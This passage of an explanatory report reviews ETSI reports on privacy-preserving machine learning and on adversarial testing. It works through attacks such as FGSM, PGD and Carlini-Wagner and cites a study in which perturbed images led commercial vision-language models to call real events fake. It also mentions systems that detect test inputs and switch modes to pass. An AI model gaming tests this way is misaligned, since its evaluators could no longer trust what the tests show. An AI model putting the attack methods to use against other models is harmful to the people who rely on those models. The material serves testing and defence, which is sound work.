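where δ′ is an extra failure probability. With δ′ at one in a million, the total falls from 170 to about 12. Abadi and colleagues' accountant gives lower totals still for the same noise.

The final privacy figure, ε, can be misleading if it doesn't count every use of the data. Developers usually train many versions of a model to find good settings, and each version uses the data again. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, stresses that developers should publish fully quantified privacy statements that account for this tuning. It also covers user-level privacy, which protects everything one person contributed. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 per photograph can weaken to ε = 3 for someone who appears in 30 photographs.

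### The cost in accuracy

Private models are usually less accurate because clipping discards information and noise obscures it. Abadi and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on images of handwritten digits, where their network reached 98.3% accuracy without privacy, 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5.

Large models are harder to train this way because the algorithm adds noise to every parameter's gradient, and the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a billion parameters and σ = 1, the noise has a length of about 31,600 times C, while 1,000 gradients, each clipped to a maximum length of C, add up to at most 1,000 times C. Training can still work because most of the noise points in directions unrelated to the gradient, but developers need much larger batches, and therefore more data and computing power.

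Fine-tuning with privacy loses less accuracy because the model has already learned the language from other text. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021), Yu, Naik and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 87.8% at ε = 6.7, compared with 90.2% without privacy. However, at that ε, an attacker's confidence that a particular record was in the fine-tuning data could still rise from 50% to as much as 99.9%. The guarantee also doesn't cover personal details in the text used for the model's original training.

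Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, was trained with differential privacy from the beginning, which reduced its performance. It has 1 billion parameters and a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google reported that it performed about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Google also found no detectable memorisation in the usual extraction test with 50-token prompts. Because the guarantee applies to each sequence, it is weaker for a person whose details appear in many sequences.

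Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that differentially private training reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples. This happens because the training stops a model from relying on a small number of records. People with unusual records, who are the most exposed to membership inference, may therefore also get the least accurate results from a model trained this way.

### Learning from teachers' votes

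Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) is an alternative for classification tasks. The developer splits the sensitive data into separate parts and trains one model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers then vote on labels for an unlabeled public data set, and the developer adds noise to the vote counts before picking the winning labels. The developer trains a student model on the public data with these labels and releases only the student.

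Suppose 100 teacher models examine a public scan, and 83 vote "benign" and 17 "malignant". Only one teacher was trained on Anna's record, so removing it can change only one vote. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each count easily hides this change but almost never overturns a lead of 66. If the vote were 51 to 49, the noise would often decide the result. The version that ETSI cites (Papernot et al., 2018) withholds the label when too few teachers agree.

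Each label uses up some of the privacy budget, but because of differential privacy's post-processing property, anyone can then query the student indefinitely without weakening the guarantee. The method's main drawbacks are that splitting the data leaves each teacher with less to learn from, and that the developer needs suitable public data, which ETSI notes is scarce for sensitive subjects.

Some researchers have trained generative models with differential privacy and used them to produce artificial data. ETSI describes the early results as "timid" for complex data such as images under strong privacy constraints, though it considers newer energy-based models promising. An organisation could share such a generator with outside developers without releasing the original records.

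### Computing on hidden data

**Homomorphic encryption** lets a third party process data without decrypting it. A toy version of the RSA cipher shows how. It encrypts a number by raising it to the third power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31, since 64 = 33 + 31. A server that doesn't know the original numbers can multiply 8 by 31 to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. The owner decrypts 17 and gets 8, which is 2 × 4.

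This toy cipher is insecure and can only multiply. Fully homomorphic schemes can both add and multiply, which is enough in principle for any computation, but ETSI lists three drawbacks that severely limit their use: they are slow, support a limited set of operations, and accumulate noise. The noise, a random component that makes the encryption secure, grows with each operation, especially multiplication. Eventually it makes decryption fail unless the server refreshes the encrypted data, which itself takes a lot of computation. Neural networks also use functions that are neither additions nor multiplications, so developers have to replace or approximate them.

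*CryptoNets* (2016), an early demonstration by Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, classified encrypted images of handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. Each run could process 4,096 images, or about 59,000 an hour, but took 250 seconds on a PC even for a single image. Later schemes are faster, but modern language models are far larger than that network.

**Multi-party computation** spreads the work over several parties, none of which sees the others' inputs. A common approach is secret sharing, in which the owner splits each number into random-looking shares that add up to it and gives one to each party. The parties can add numbers without communicating, because each adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder because it combines shares held by different parties. If two parties hold shares of x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, then xy includes the terms x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, which they have to exchange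 masked messages to compute. A large model performs billions of multiplications for each answer, so network traffic becomes a major bottleneck. The method also depends on the parties not colluding, since they could recover the inputs by combining their shares.

ETSI also mentions trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor. They are usually much faster than either cryptographic method, but users have to trust the hardware and its maker.

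### Adding up measurements without seeing them

Many tasks need only a total, such as how many people use a feature or have a symptom. Collecting individual answers is risky even without names, because other details can identify people. ETSI cites the finding that 87% of the US population (216 million of 248 million people) were probably unique by their combination of postcode, gender and date of birth. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group on privacy-preserving measurement is developing a protocol for such totals.

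Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, specify the protocol, known as DAP. Each client splits its answer into two shares for two servers, the leader and the helper. Suppose three patients answer 1 for yes or 0 for no, and everyone keeps only the last digit of each sum:

| | Answer | Leader's share | Helper's share |
|---|---|---|---|
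| Patient A | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Patient B | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Patient C | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Patient A's answer is yes, encoded as 1. The patient picks 7 at random, then chooses 4 so that the two shares add up to 11, which ends in 1. Either share alone could belong to a yes or a no. The leader adds its shares to get 15 and keeps only the last digit, 5. The helper gets 17 and keeps 7. The collector, who wants the result, adds 5 and 7 to get 12 and keeps the 2. Two patients answered yes, and neither server's shares reveal which two. Real deployments use far larger numbers so that totals don't wrap around.

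A dishonest client could distort the total by submitting shares that add up to 9. In Prio3, each client therefore attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden answer is within the permitted range and reveals nothing else about it. The proof cannot show that the answer is true, so a patient can still answer 1 when the truth is 0.

The servers also have to prevent a collector from comparing totals. If a collector could get a total of 40, wait for one more report and then get 41, the difference would reveal the new answer. The servers therefore use each report once and release each batch once. They also enforce a minimum batch size, although the draft by Geoghegan and colleagues doesn't prescribe a number. Even a minimum of 100 would not stop an attacker who submitted 99 fake reports and subtracted them from the total. The draft suggests authenticating clients and limiting how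 many reports each can send.

Privacy holds if at least one server is honest, but the total is reliable only if both are. An operator could also undermine privacy by accident, for example if both servers stored unencrypted shares with the same cloud provider. If a deployment uses differential privacy, which is optional, each server can add its own noise, so the result stays private even if the other server is malicious. Without it, DAP hides the individual answers but puts no mathematical limit on what the total reveals.

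The same arithmetic can add up model updates in federated learning. The server would then receive the total instead of an individual update from which it could calculate a patient's age and blood pressure.

DAP is still a draft. Version 20 appeared on 21 October 2026 and expires on 24 April 2027 unless the IETF working group replaces it. The IETF lists it as having working group consensus and awaiting a write-up. The group had aimed to submit it for publication by December 2023. Recent versions have changed the message format, so developers who adopt it now will probably have to update their software.

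### Weak remedies and remaining attacks

TR 104 225 also lists simpler techniques from ETSI's original problem statement. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. This reduces overfitting, which is when a model does better on training data than on new data. Many membership inference attacks exploit that difference, so dropout may weaken them. Weight normalisation changes how the training algorithm represents parameters, and dimensionality reduction uses only inputs that occur a certain number of times. In selective gradient sharing, participants in federated learning send only part of each update.

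ETSI adds, citing work by Melis and colleagues, that such remedies are often very limited and not particularly robust. In the earlier example of an update from one patient, the server found the patient's age by dividing one number by another, so withholding all the other numbers would not have hidden it. Dropout has a similar weakness because it reduces overfitting on average but may leave some unusual records exposed.

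ETSI also warns that attacks can succeed despite differential privacy, and that researchers have not documented the practical strength of its guarantees very well. For example, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed faces from face recognition models in a 2020 paper and found that standard differential privacy gave little protection. ETSI calls these results very preliminary. They are consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which typically covers one photograph at a time, because a recognition model has to learn what each person looks like, usually from many photographs.

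Differential privacy protects against only two of the four attacks in ETSI TR 104 225. It directly limits membership inference, and a strong guarantee makes it hard to reconstruct an individual record. It does not prevent property inference. If most of a bank's customers are over 60, removing one customer hardly changes that fact, so a differentially private model can still reveal it. Differential privacy also does not stop an attacker from copying a model, although the copy keeps the original's privacy guarantee because post-processing cannot weaken it.

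People can sometimes protect themselves, for example by playing quiet noise that stops speech recognition software from transcribing a conversation. ETSI describes a technique for this by Chiquier and colleagues, which uses two seconds of speech to predict which noise will disrupt the words that follow. The researchers trained it on Western speech and did not test it on people with speech impediments, so it may work less well for others.

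### Guidance from NIST and ISO/IEC

TR 104 225 explains differential privacy but not how to judge a supplier's claim about it. NIST Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), addresses that problem. The final version replaced a December 2023 draft on 6 March 2025. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. No finite ε above zero justifies that promise on its own.

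Near and colleagues organise the assessment as a pyramid in which each level depends on those below. The top level contains ε and the unit of privacy, which defines whether the guarantee covers, for example, a person or a single record. The base includes ordinary security and how an organisation collects data, since a small ε is of little use if an intruder can copy the raw records. The guidelines cover machine learning and also describe "privacy hazards", common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. NIST (2025) published Python notebooks with the guidelines to demonstrate the techniques.

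The NIST Privacy Framework helps an organisation manage privacy risk as a whole. NIST (2026) released the final version 1.1 on 8 December 2026. The framework has three parts. The Core lists activities and outcomes under five functions: Govern, Identify, Control, Communicate and Protect. Organizational Profiles compare current practice with a target, and Tiers help an organisation judge whether its processes and resources are sufficient.

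Version 1.1 of the NIST Privacy Framework adds a section on AI. According to *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026), the section covers models trained on data collected without consent, models that infer sensitive details about people, and bias that carries over from training data into decisions. It suggests that teams assign responsibility for privacy and decide how much personal data a model needs. A hospital could use the section to decide whether to train a model at all, then use NIST SP 800-226 to assess a supplier's ε, the measure of privacy loss in differential privacy.

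ISO/IEC 27091, a companion to the AI security standard 27090, will give guidance on privacy throughout the life of an AI system. It applies to organisations of every type and size that develop or use AI. ISO/IEC (2026) registered it as a final draft on 13 July 2026, the stage before the formal vote on publication. After briefly reading an earlier draft, a practitioner in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091 AI privacy DIS* (2025) found the guidance useful but generic and had concerns about its scope, focus and coverage.

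| Document | Status | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI TR 104 225 | Published April 2024 | Overview of attacks and protections |
| NIST SP 800-226 | Final, March 2025 | Judging claims about differential privacy |
| NIST Privacy Framework 1.1 | Final, December 2026 | Managing privacy risk across an organisation |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | Final draft, July 2026 | Managing privacy risk in AI systems |
| IETF DAP | Working draft 20, October 2026 | Collecting totals without individual answers |

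### Errors in TR 104 225

Several statements in TR 104 225 are wrong, and some could mislead a developer. The most serious error concerns differential privacy. ETSI states that the probability of a person being exposed to a privacy risk "is the same" whether or not the system uses their data. The definition only requires the two probabilities to be within a factor of e^ε of each other, plus an additive term δ. It guarantees that they are equal only if ε and δ are both zero. In that case, replacing the records one at a time would never change the output distribution, so the model could not learn anything from the data.

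In January 2020, NIST released a general Privacy Framework that applied without regard to any particular technology, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *NIST Issues Privacy Framework Version 1.0* (2020). ETSI describes it as an "AI Privacy Framework" based on transparency, respect for individual privacy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice, but it is built on the five functions. NIST (2025) listed the section on AI as new in its draft of version 1.1, a year after ETSI published its report. ETSI describes the framework's three-part structure correctly, but its numbered reference for the framework leads to a paper on evading backdoor detection.

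ETSI also cites the wrong paper for Poplar, a protocol for finding the answers that clients report most often, known as heavy hitters. The cited paper is about the "Poplar optimization algorithm", a technique for numerical optimisation and image segmentation that is unrelated to private measurement. The IRTF (2026), the IETF's research counterpart, specifies Poplar1 for finding heavy hitters in the cryptographic draft behind DAP. ETSI should have cited *Lightweight Techniques for Private Heavy Hitters* (2021) by Boneh and colleagues. ETSI's diagram of the measurement system is also out of date, since it shows two helpers and DAP now allows only one.

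ETSI states that privacy attacks can succeed in federated learning despite differential privacy, citing *Manipulation attacks in local differential privacy* by Cheu and colleagues. That paper is about participants who send false data to distort a result, which threatens integrity rather than privacy. Similarly, ETSI's clause on reactive responses to attacks deals almost entirely with detecting backdoors and gives no procedure for responding after a model has leaked personal data.

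## Generating test inputs that make a model fail

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, July 2024) describes how testers can find inputs that make a machine learning model fail. The report is purely advisory. Most of its methods come from research on image classifiers, and the newest work it cites dates from 2021.

### Why models need different tests

Programmers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code, but a model's fault may lie in its training data. ETSI therefore says that security testing should also cover that data and any data from which the system keeps learning. A system that learns after release can give different answers to the same input at different times, and its security can degrade. It is also harder to tell whether a model has passed a test than whether ordinary software has. A payroll program has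 one correct answer for each employee, but nobody can list in advance the right output for every photograph a car's camera might take.

ETSI divides testing into three parts. Testing techniques generate the inputs, test oracles determine whether each test passed or failed, and test adequacy criteria measure progress and help testers decide when to stop. For a traffic sign model, an input might be a photograph of a stop sign with faint noise added, and the oracle might be the rule that the noise must not change the label.

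TR 104 066 covers only the machine learning component. ETSI says testers also need to check how the component works with the rest of the system, but the report leaves out integration testing. For example, a face recognition model could reject every altered photograph in the laboratory while the door it controls opens whenever the model crashes. According to *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, another ETSI report, TR 103 910, covers the testing of whole systems based on machine learning. TR 104 066 also has no method for prompt injection, which calls for different tests.

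ETSI also warns about systems that recognise test inputs and switch to a special mode to pass. A developer could build this in deliberately, or cause something similar by accident by training a model on published adversarial examples that a laboratory later used to test it.

### Methods from software testing

**Coverage-guided fuzzing** feeds a program many randomly altered inputs. Tools such as American Fuzzy Lop flip bits in a file, keep the altered files that reach new parts of the code, and alter those further. This doesn't work directly on a neural network, which runs nearly the same code for every input. TensorFuzz, a 2018 tool by Odena and Goodfellow, compares the network's internal values instead. It adds white noise to an image and keeps the result if the values it produces are far enough from those of every earlier image it kept. Suppose the threshold is 1, and the only earlier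 image gave two neurons the values (0.3, 2.9). The tool discards a new image that gives (0.2, 3.1), which is 0.22 away, but keeps one that gives (4.0, 0.5), which is 4.4 away.

**Metamorphic testing** starts from tests that the model already passes and uses known relationships between outputs to create new ones. ETSI's example is the sine function, for which sin x = sin(x + 2π). A tester can check a sine program against this rule without knowing the sine of any number. For a traffic sign model, the rule might be that darkening a photograph slightly should not change its label. A tester with 1,000 correctly labelled photographs and five levels of darkening would get 5,000 new tests without labelling any more photographs. The difficulty is finding rules that are true for every input. For example, the rule that mirroring a photograph should not change its label works for a cat but fails for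 a "turn left" sign.

**Differential testing** runs the same input through the system under test and a reference system, and treats any difference in their outputs as a suspected fault. Two good models seldom give different outputs on random inputs, so DeepXplore (Pei et al., 2017) uses the gradients of both models to search for inputs on which they do. ETSI notes that the reference system also has errors. These can cause false alarms, and the test misses any mistake that both models make.

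### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Testers usually want the smallest change that makes a model fail, because people and defences are less likely to notice it. ETSI describes three common measures of size. Take a perturbation that changes four features by (3, 0, −4, 0):

- The L0 distance is the number of features that change, here 2.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5.
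- The L∞ (L-infinity) distance is the largest change to any one feature, here 4.

A perturbation with a small L0 distance changes only a few pixels, while one with a small L∞ distance may change the whole image faintly. The same perturbation can be small by one measure and large by another. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research data set, have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and often limit the L∞ distance to 8/255, or eight brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Changing every number by that amount gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the common L2 limit of 0.5.

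None of these measures accounts for every change a person would overlook. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixels, sometimes by a lot, but a person would still recognise the object. ETSI includes an attack that searches for a rotation and shift that makes the model fail, but gives no distance for it.

### Attacks that use the gradient

Training uses the gradient to adjust a model's parameters. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed and compute how to change the *input* to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from 2014, does this in one step:

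x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Here x is the original input and ε is the step size. The method moves every feature by ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss. For a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong answer, the tester computes the loss for that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Suppose a classifier multiplies three features by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the results, and chooses class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The input (1, 1, 1) scores 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the classifier chooses A. An attacker can lower the score by reducing the features with positive weights and increasing the one with a negative weight. Changing each feature by ε = 0.5 gives the input (0.5, 1.5, 0.5), which scores 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, so the classifier chooses B.

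Each unit of ε lowers the score by 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the score reaches zero at ε = 1.5 / 3.5, or about 0.43. Any larger step flips the class. The best change is different if the attacker wants to keep a different distance small:

| Distance to minimise | Change that brings the score to zero | Size |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.43, +0.43, −0.43) | 0.43 |
| L2 | (−0.57, +0.29, −0.14) | 0.65 |
| L0 | (−0.75, 0, 0) | 1 feature |

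The example also shows why images are so vulnerable. If a classifier had 3,072 features with the same average weight and the same score of 1.5, the necessary step would be 1,024 times smaller, or about 0.0004, which is less than one brightness step. With equal weights, random noise of the same size would typically move the score about 55 times less than FGSM does, because most of its changes would cancel out.

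FGSM finds the change that most increases a linear classifier's loss within a given L∞ limit, but only approximates it for a neural network, where the gradient varies with the input. ETSI describes ε, the limit on how much each pixel can change, as small enough to go undetected, but the value it quotes from the original research is 0.25. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a quarter of the brightness range, which people can easily see.

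The basic iterative method takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at xₙ))

α is the size of one step, and "clip" moves any feature that has gone more than ε from its original value back to that limit. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, a feature that starts at 1 and moves down goes to 0.8, then 0.6, and then 0.5 instead of 0.4. ETSI uses the name projected gradient descent (PGD) for the version that starts from a random point near the input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues, showed that PGD is much stronger than FGSM, as *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) recounts. Its results depend heavily on the step size, so Croce and Hein developed auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size as it runs.

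FGSM and PGD work within a fixed limit on the perturbation. The Carlini-Wagner attack of 2017 instead looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, by minimising

distance(x′, x) + c · f(x′)

The function f is zero or less once the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and positive until then. The constant c sets how much success matters compared with keeping the change small. In the linear example, f can be the score, or zero once the score is negative, and the distance can be the squared L2 distance. At c = 0.3, the best change lowers the score only to 0.71, so the attack fails. From c = 0.57 upwards, the best change is the L2 change in the table, which brings the score to zero. Testers therefore run the attack repeatedly with different values of c, which makes it slow.

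Other gradient attacks in TR 104 066 build on the same ideas. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes the most influential features one at a time, which keeps the L0 distance small. DeepFool treats the model as linear, moves the input to the nearest class boundary and repeats until the class changes. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) refines DeepFool so that the altered input stays closer to the original.

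### Testing without access to the internals

An outside tester often cannot compute the gradient but can estimate it from the model's outputs. The ZOO attack (short for zeroth-order optimisation) changes one feature slightly in both directions and compares the scores. In the linear example, raising the first feature to 1.01 gives a score of 1.52, and lowering it to 0.99 gives 1.48. The difference of 0.04, divided by the distance of 0.02, is 2, which equals the feature's weight.

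This takes two queries per feature. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so one full estimate would take about 300,000 queries. ZOO reduces this number by choosing features at random and working on a smaller version of the image. Another attack, SPSA, changes all the features at once in random directions, so each rough estimate takes only two queries. ETSI says that SPSA is more reliable at finding adversarial examples but difficult to tune, and that its examples are often worse than those from other attacks.

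Other attacks search without a gradient. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake. GenAttack uses a genetic algorithm to combine the altered images that come closest to producing the target answer. The boundary attack needs only the model's final label. It starts with an image changed so much that the model already mislabels it, then moves back towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

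A tester can also attack a **substitute model**, which performs the same task and whose internals are available, and then try the resulting images on the real target. This often works because adversarial examples transfer between models, even when they have different structures or training data. ETSI cites research with several explanations, including that models may learn the same fragile patterns from their data or that their gradients may point in similar directions.

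Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, showed that adversarial examples can transfer to commercial systems that describe and discuss images. They ran ordinary PGD on several public CLIP-family models, which represent images and text in a common form, and limited most perturbations to 8/255. In one test, they altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events so that the public models would associate them with the words "fake news". When asked whether the events were real, Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5% of attempts, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in 100%.

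Making a model give a specific wrong answer was harder than making it give any wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten public figures so that a model would mistake one for another. The four models that did not refuse to identify people failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the researchers had chosen in only 22% to 54%. The researchers picked suitable images by hand for their case studies, and images with a lot of text were harder to attack. But an attacker can also pick images and test them privately before using them.

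ETSI concludes that a database of adversarial examples is worth building because the examples transfer, meaning that inputs made to fool one model can also fool others. Testers can reuse the database with little effort, but a model that passes may still be weak. The stored images were made to exploit weaknesses in other models, and a new attack on the model itself could reveal different ones.

### Cost, queries and quality

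These rows come from ETSI's table comparing the techniques. "Quality" refers mainly to how close the examples stay to the original input.

| Technique | Access to internals | Computational efficiency | Query efficiency | Quality of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Full | High | High | Low |
| Basic iterative method / PGD | Full | Low | High | Medium |
| DeepFool | Full | High | Low | High |
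| FAB | Full | High | Medium | Very high |
| Carlini-Wagner | Full | Low | Low | Very high |
| Substitute model | None | Low | Low | Depends on the attack used |
| ZOO | None | Low | Medium | High |
| Square Attack | None | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Boundary attack | None | Low | Low | Medium |

A tester with many models to check might start with FGSM, which needs only one gradient per image, and then use Carlini-Wagner on the models that withstand it. For a paid service that limits queries, the query column matters more.

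The ratings are only a rough guide, since ETSI does not define high or low. Some also conflict with the text. Square Attack's query efficiency is low in the table but high in the description. The table also lists universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a model on almost any image, among the attacks that need no knowledge of the model. But the method ETSI describes uses DeepFool, which needs the model's gradient.

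Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, measured such differences directly. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. (A forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass computes the gradient.) Their score compares the size of the perturbations an attack finds with the smallest that any of the attacks found, so 100% means that it always matched the best. These are results for CIFAR-10 and the L∞ distance:

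| Attack | ETSI's quality rating | Score | Passes | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | Not rated separately | 97.5% | 1,530 | 712 |
| Basic iterative method | Medium | 94.6% | 1,988 | 692 |
| FGSM | Low | 62.9% | 60 | 8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Very high | 62.5% | 1,961 | 2,314 |
| DeepFool | High | 46.8% | 257 | 64 |

This order differs sharply from ETSI's, partly because the test limits the number of passes, while Carlini-Wagner normally runs for up to 10,000 steps, repeated several times. The last three rows also come from a list of the worst-performing implementations. ETSI's rating may be fair for an attacker with plenty of time, but a tester with limited time would do better with auto-PGD. Carlini-Wagner succeeded on only 86.2% of images in this test, although ETSI states that it always finds an adversarial example because it has no limit on the size of the perturbation.

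The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of attack. For the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The toolbox restarted the attack five times by default instead of once, which used up the allowed passes. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors in the attack code, some of which made attacks crash. Two laboratories may therefore get very different results for the same model, even if both report using auto-PGD.

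### Why weak attacks give false assurance

A failed attack can mean that the model is robust or that the attack was poor. Suppose the developer of the linear classifier adds a defence that rounds each feature to the nearest whole number. A tiny change to (1, 1, 1) now has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. A tester who relied on FGSM would report perfect robustness. But if an attacker moves each feature by 0.51, the input becomes (0.49, 1.51, 0.49), which rounds to (0, 2, 0) and scores −2. The defence has only raised the smallest successful step from 0.43 to just over 0.5. Researchers call this problem gradient masking.

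An **adaptive attack** takes the defence into account. Here the attacker could ignore the rounding when computing the gradient and apply it only when checking the result. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested both approaches on web-shop pages that AI agents have to process. Against attackers who did not know the defence, the model's accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression of the images and 39.6% with added noise. Against adaptive attackers, it fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. The samples were small, but the drops are well outside the margins of error.

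Many published defences have failed in the same way. Carlini and Wagner broke ten in one 2017 paper, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at over thirty peer-reviewed defences. By 2020, many developers were trying adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that these attacks were often too weak. Developers have little incentive to find an attack that breaks their own defence, which is a good reason to have someone else test it.

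Combining attacks can also reveal more failures. Suppose one attack fools a model on 40 of 100 images, another on 38, and 30 of these images are the same. Together they fool it on 48, so the model is robust on at most 52 images. With only the first attack, that limit would be 60. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, published in 2020, combines two versions of auto-PGD with FAB and Square Attack. Because Square Attack doesn't use the gradient, it can succeed where gradient masking makes the others fail. AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image models.

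The gap between attacks is smaller for models without gradient masking, but it can still change which of two models looks more robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for PGD with 100 steps and for AutoAttack on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. For eleven robust models, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. One model was 2.4 points more accurate than another under PGD but 0.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

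TR 104 066 leaves out ensembles and adaptive attacks. ETSI describes auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack separately, and cites the paper that introduced AutoAttack only for auto-PGD. It cites *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide that recommends adaptive attacks, only for a remark about how hard SPSA is to tune. A laboratory could therefore follow the report and still pass the classifier with the rounding defence. To avoid this, the laboratory could run AutoAttack first, then design an attack for whatever defence the model has.

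Designing adaptive attacks takes expertise, although AI agents can do part of the work. In the final version of their study, Carlini and colleagues found that a group of agents broke 37% of defences from real research code and 87% of simplified ones written for a course. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences and the later Opus 4 broke 30%. Current models are much more capable, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) used agents to adjust and blend Carlini-Wagner, JSMA and an attack that bends parts of the image. The resulting images transferred better to models that the agents could not inspect.

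### How robust image models are now

The main defence that has remained effective is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. It requires a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack. With ten PGD steps per batch, training takes about eleven times as many passes through the model as usual. The largest CIFAR-10 run cited in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) used 300 million different images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

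*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 robust models from RobustBench, published up to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 8/255. An attacker could therefore cause an error on about a quarter of the images with changes of at most eight brightness steps. The best ordinary model scored 99.5% on unaltered images, so the protection also reduced accuracy when nobody was attacking.

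For the larger photographs in ImageNet, robust models averaged 73.1% on ordinary images and 46.7% under attack, even though the limit was only 4/255. Models with the same structure but without adversarial training scored 8.5 points higher on ordinary images. Bunzel notes that papers on robustness rarely report this loss of accuracy. A company that sees only a model's 84% score cannot tell whether adversarial training lowered its accuracy by two points or ten.

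Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The units in their network influence one another like coupled pendulums and start in random states. To account for this randomness, the team used a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random draws, so the result is not directly comparable with Bunzel's 75.28%. An earlier defence that cleans up images before classification scored 71.29% under the same test. The team checked for gradient masking with Square Attack, transferred examples and attacks of increasing strength. The robustness depended on a narrow choice of settings and dropped sharply when the number of dimensions in each unit increased from two to four. Many earlier defences failed, so the result needs to be tested with an independent adaptive attack before anyone relies on it.

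All these figures apply to one kind of perturbation at one size. A model trained to resist faint noise may still fail when an attacker rotates the image or changes a few pixels completely. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a test in which Dai and colleagues ran nine attacks at 20 strengths against 16 models. When they counted only the worst result across the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

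## Deciding when a model has been tested enough and whether it passed

Testers could generate adversarial examples indefinitely, so they need a rule for when to stop. They also need a way to judge each result. ETSI TR 104 066 covers stopping rules in clause 5, on test adequacy criteria, and ways to judge results in clause 6, on test oracles.

Programmers often measure how thoroughly they have tested ordinary software by code coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests have run. Tests miss any fault in a line they never run. Since a neural network runs nearly the same code every time, researchers measure coverage of its neurons instead, the small units that each combine numbers from the previous layer into a single number, called an activation.

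### Coverage metrics

**Neuron coverage** is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the measure and gives the example of a small network where a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, for a coverage of 0.625.

A single threshold does not suit every neuron, because some typically produce much larger activations than others. *DeepGauge* (2018) therefore introduced metrics based on each neuron's own range, from its lowest to its highest activation on the training data. **K-multisection coverage** divides this range into k equal sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. **Neuron boundary coverage** measures how often the tests push neurons below or above their ranges, and **strong neuron activation coverage** counts only activations above them.

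Suppose one neuron's training range is 0 to 10, the tester divides it into five sections, and four test inputs give activations of 1, 3, 9 and 12:

| Metric | What the tests reach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K-multisection coverage | The sections 0–2, 2–4 and 8–10, out of five | 0.6 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Above 10 but not below 0 | 0.5 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Above 10 | 1 |

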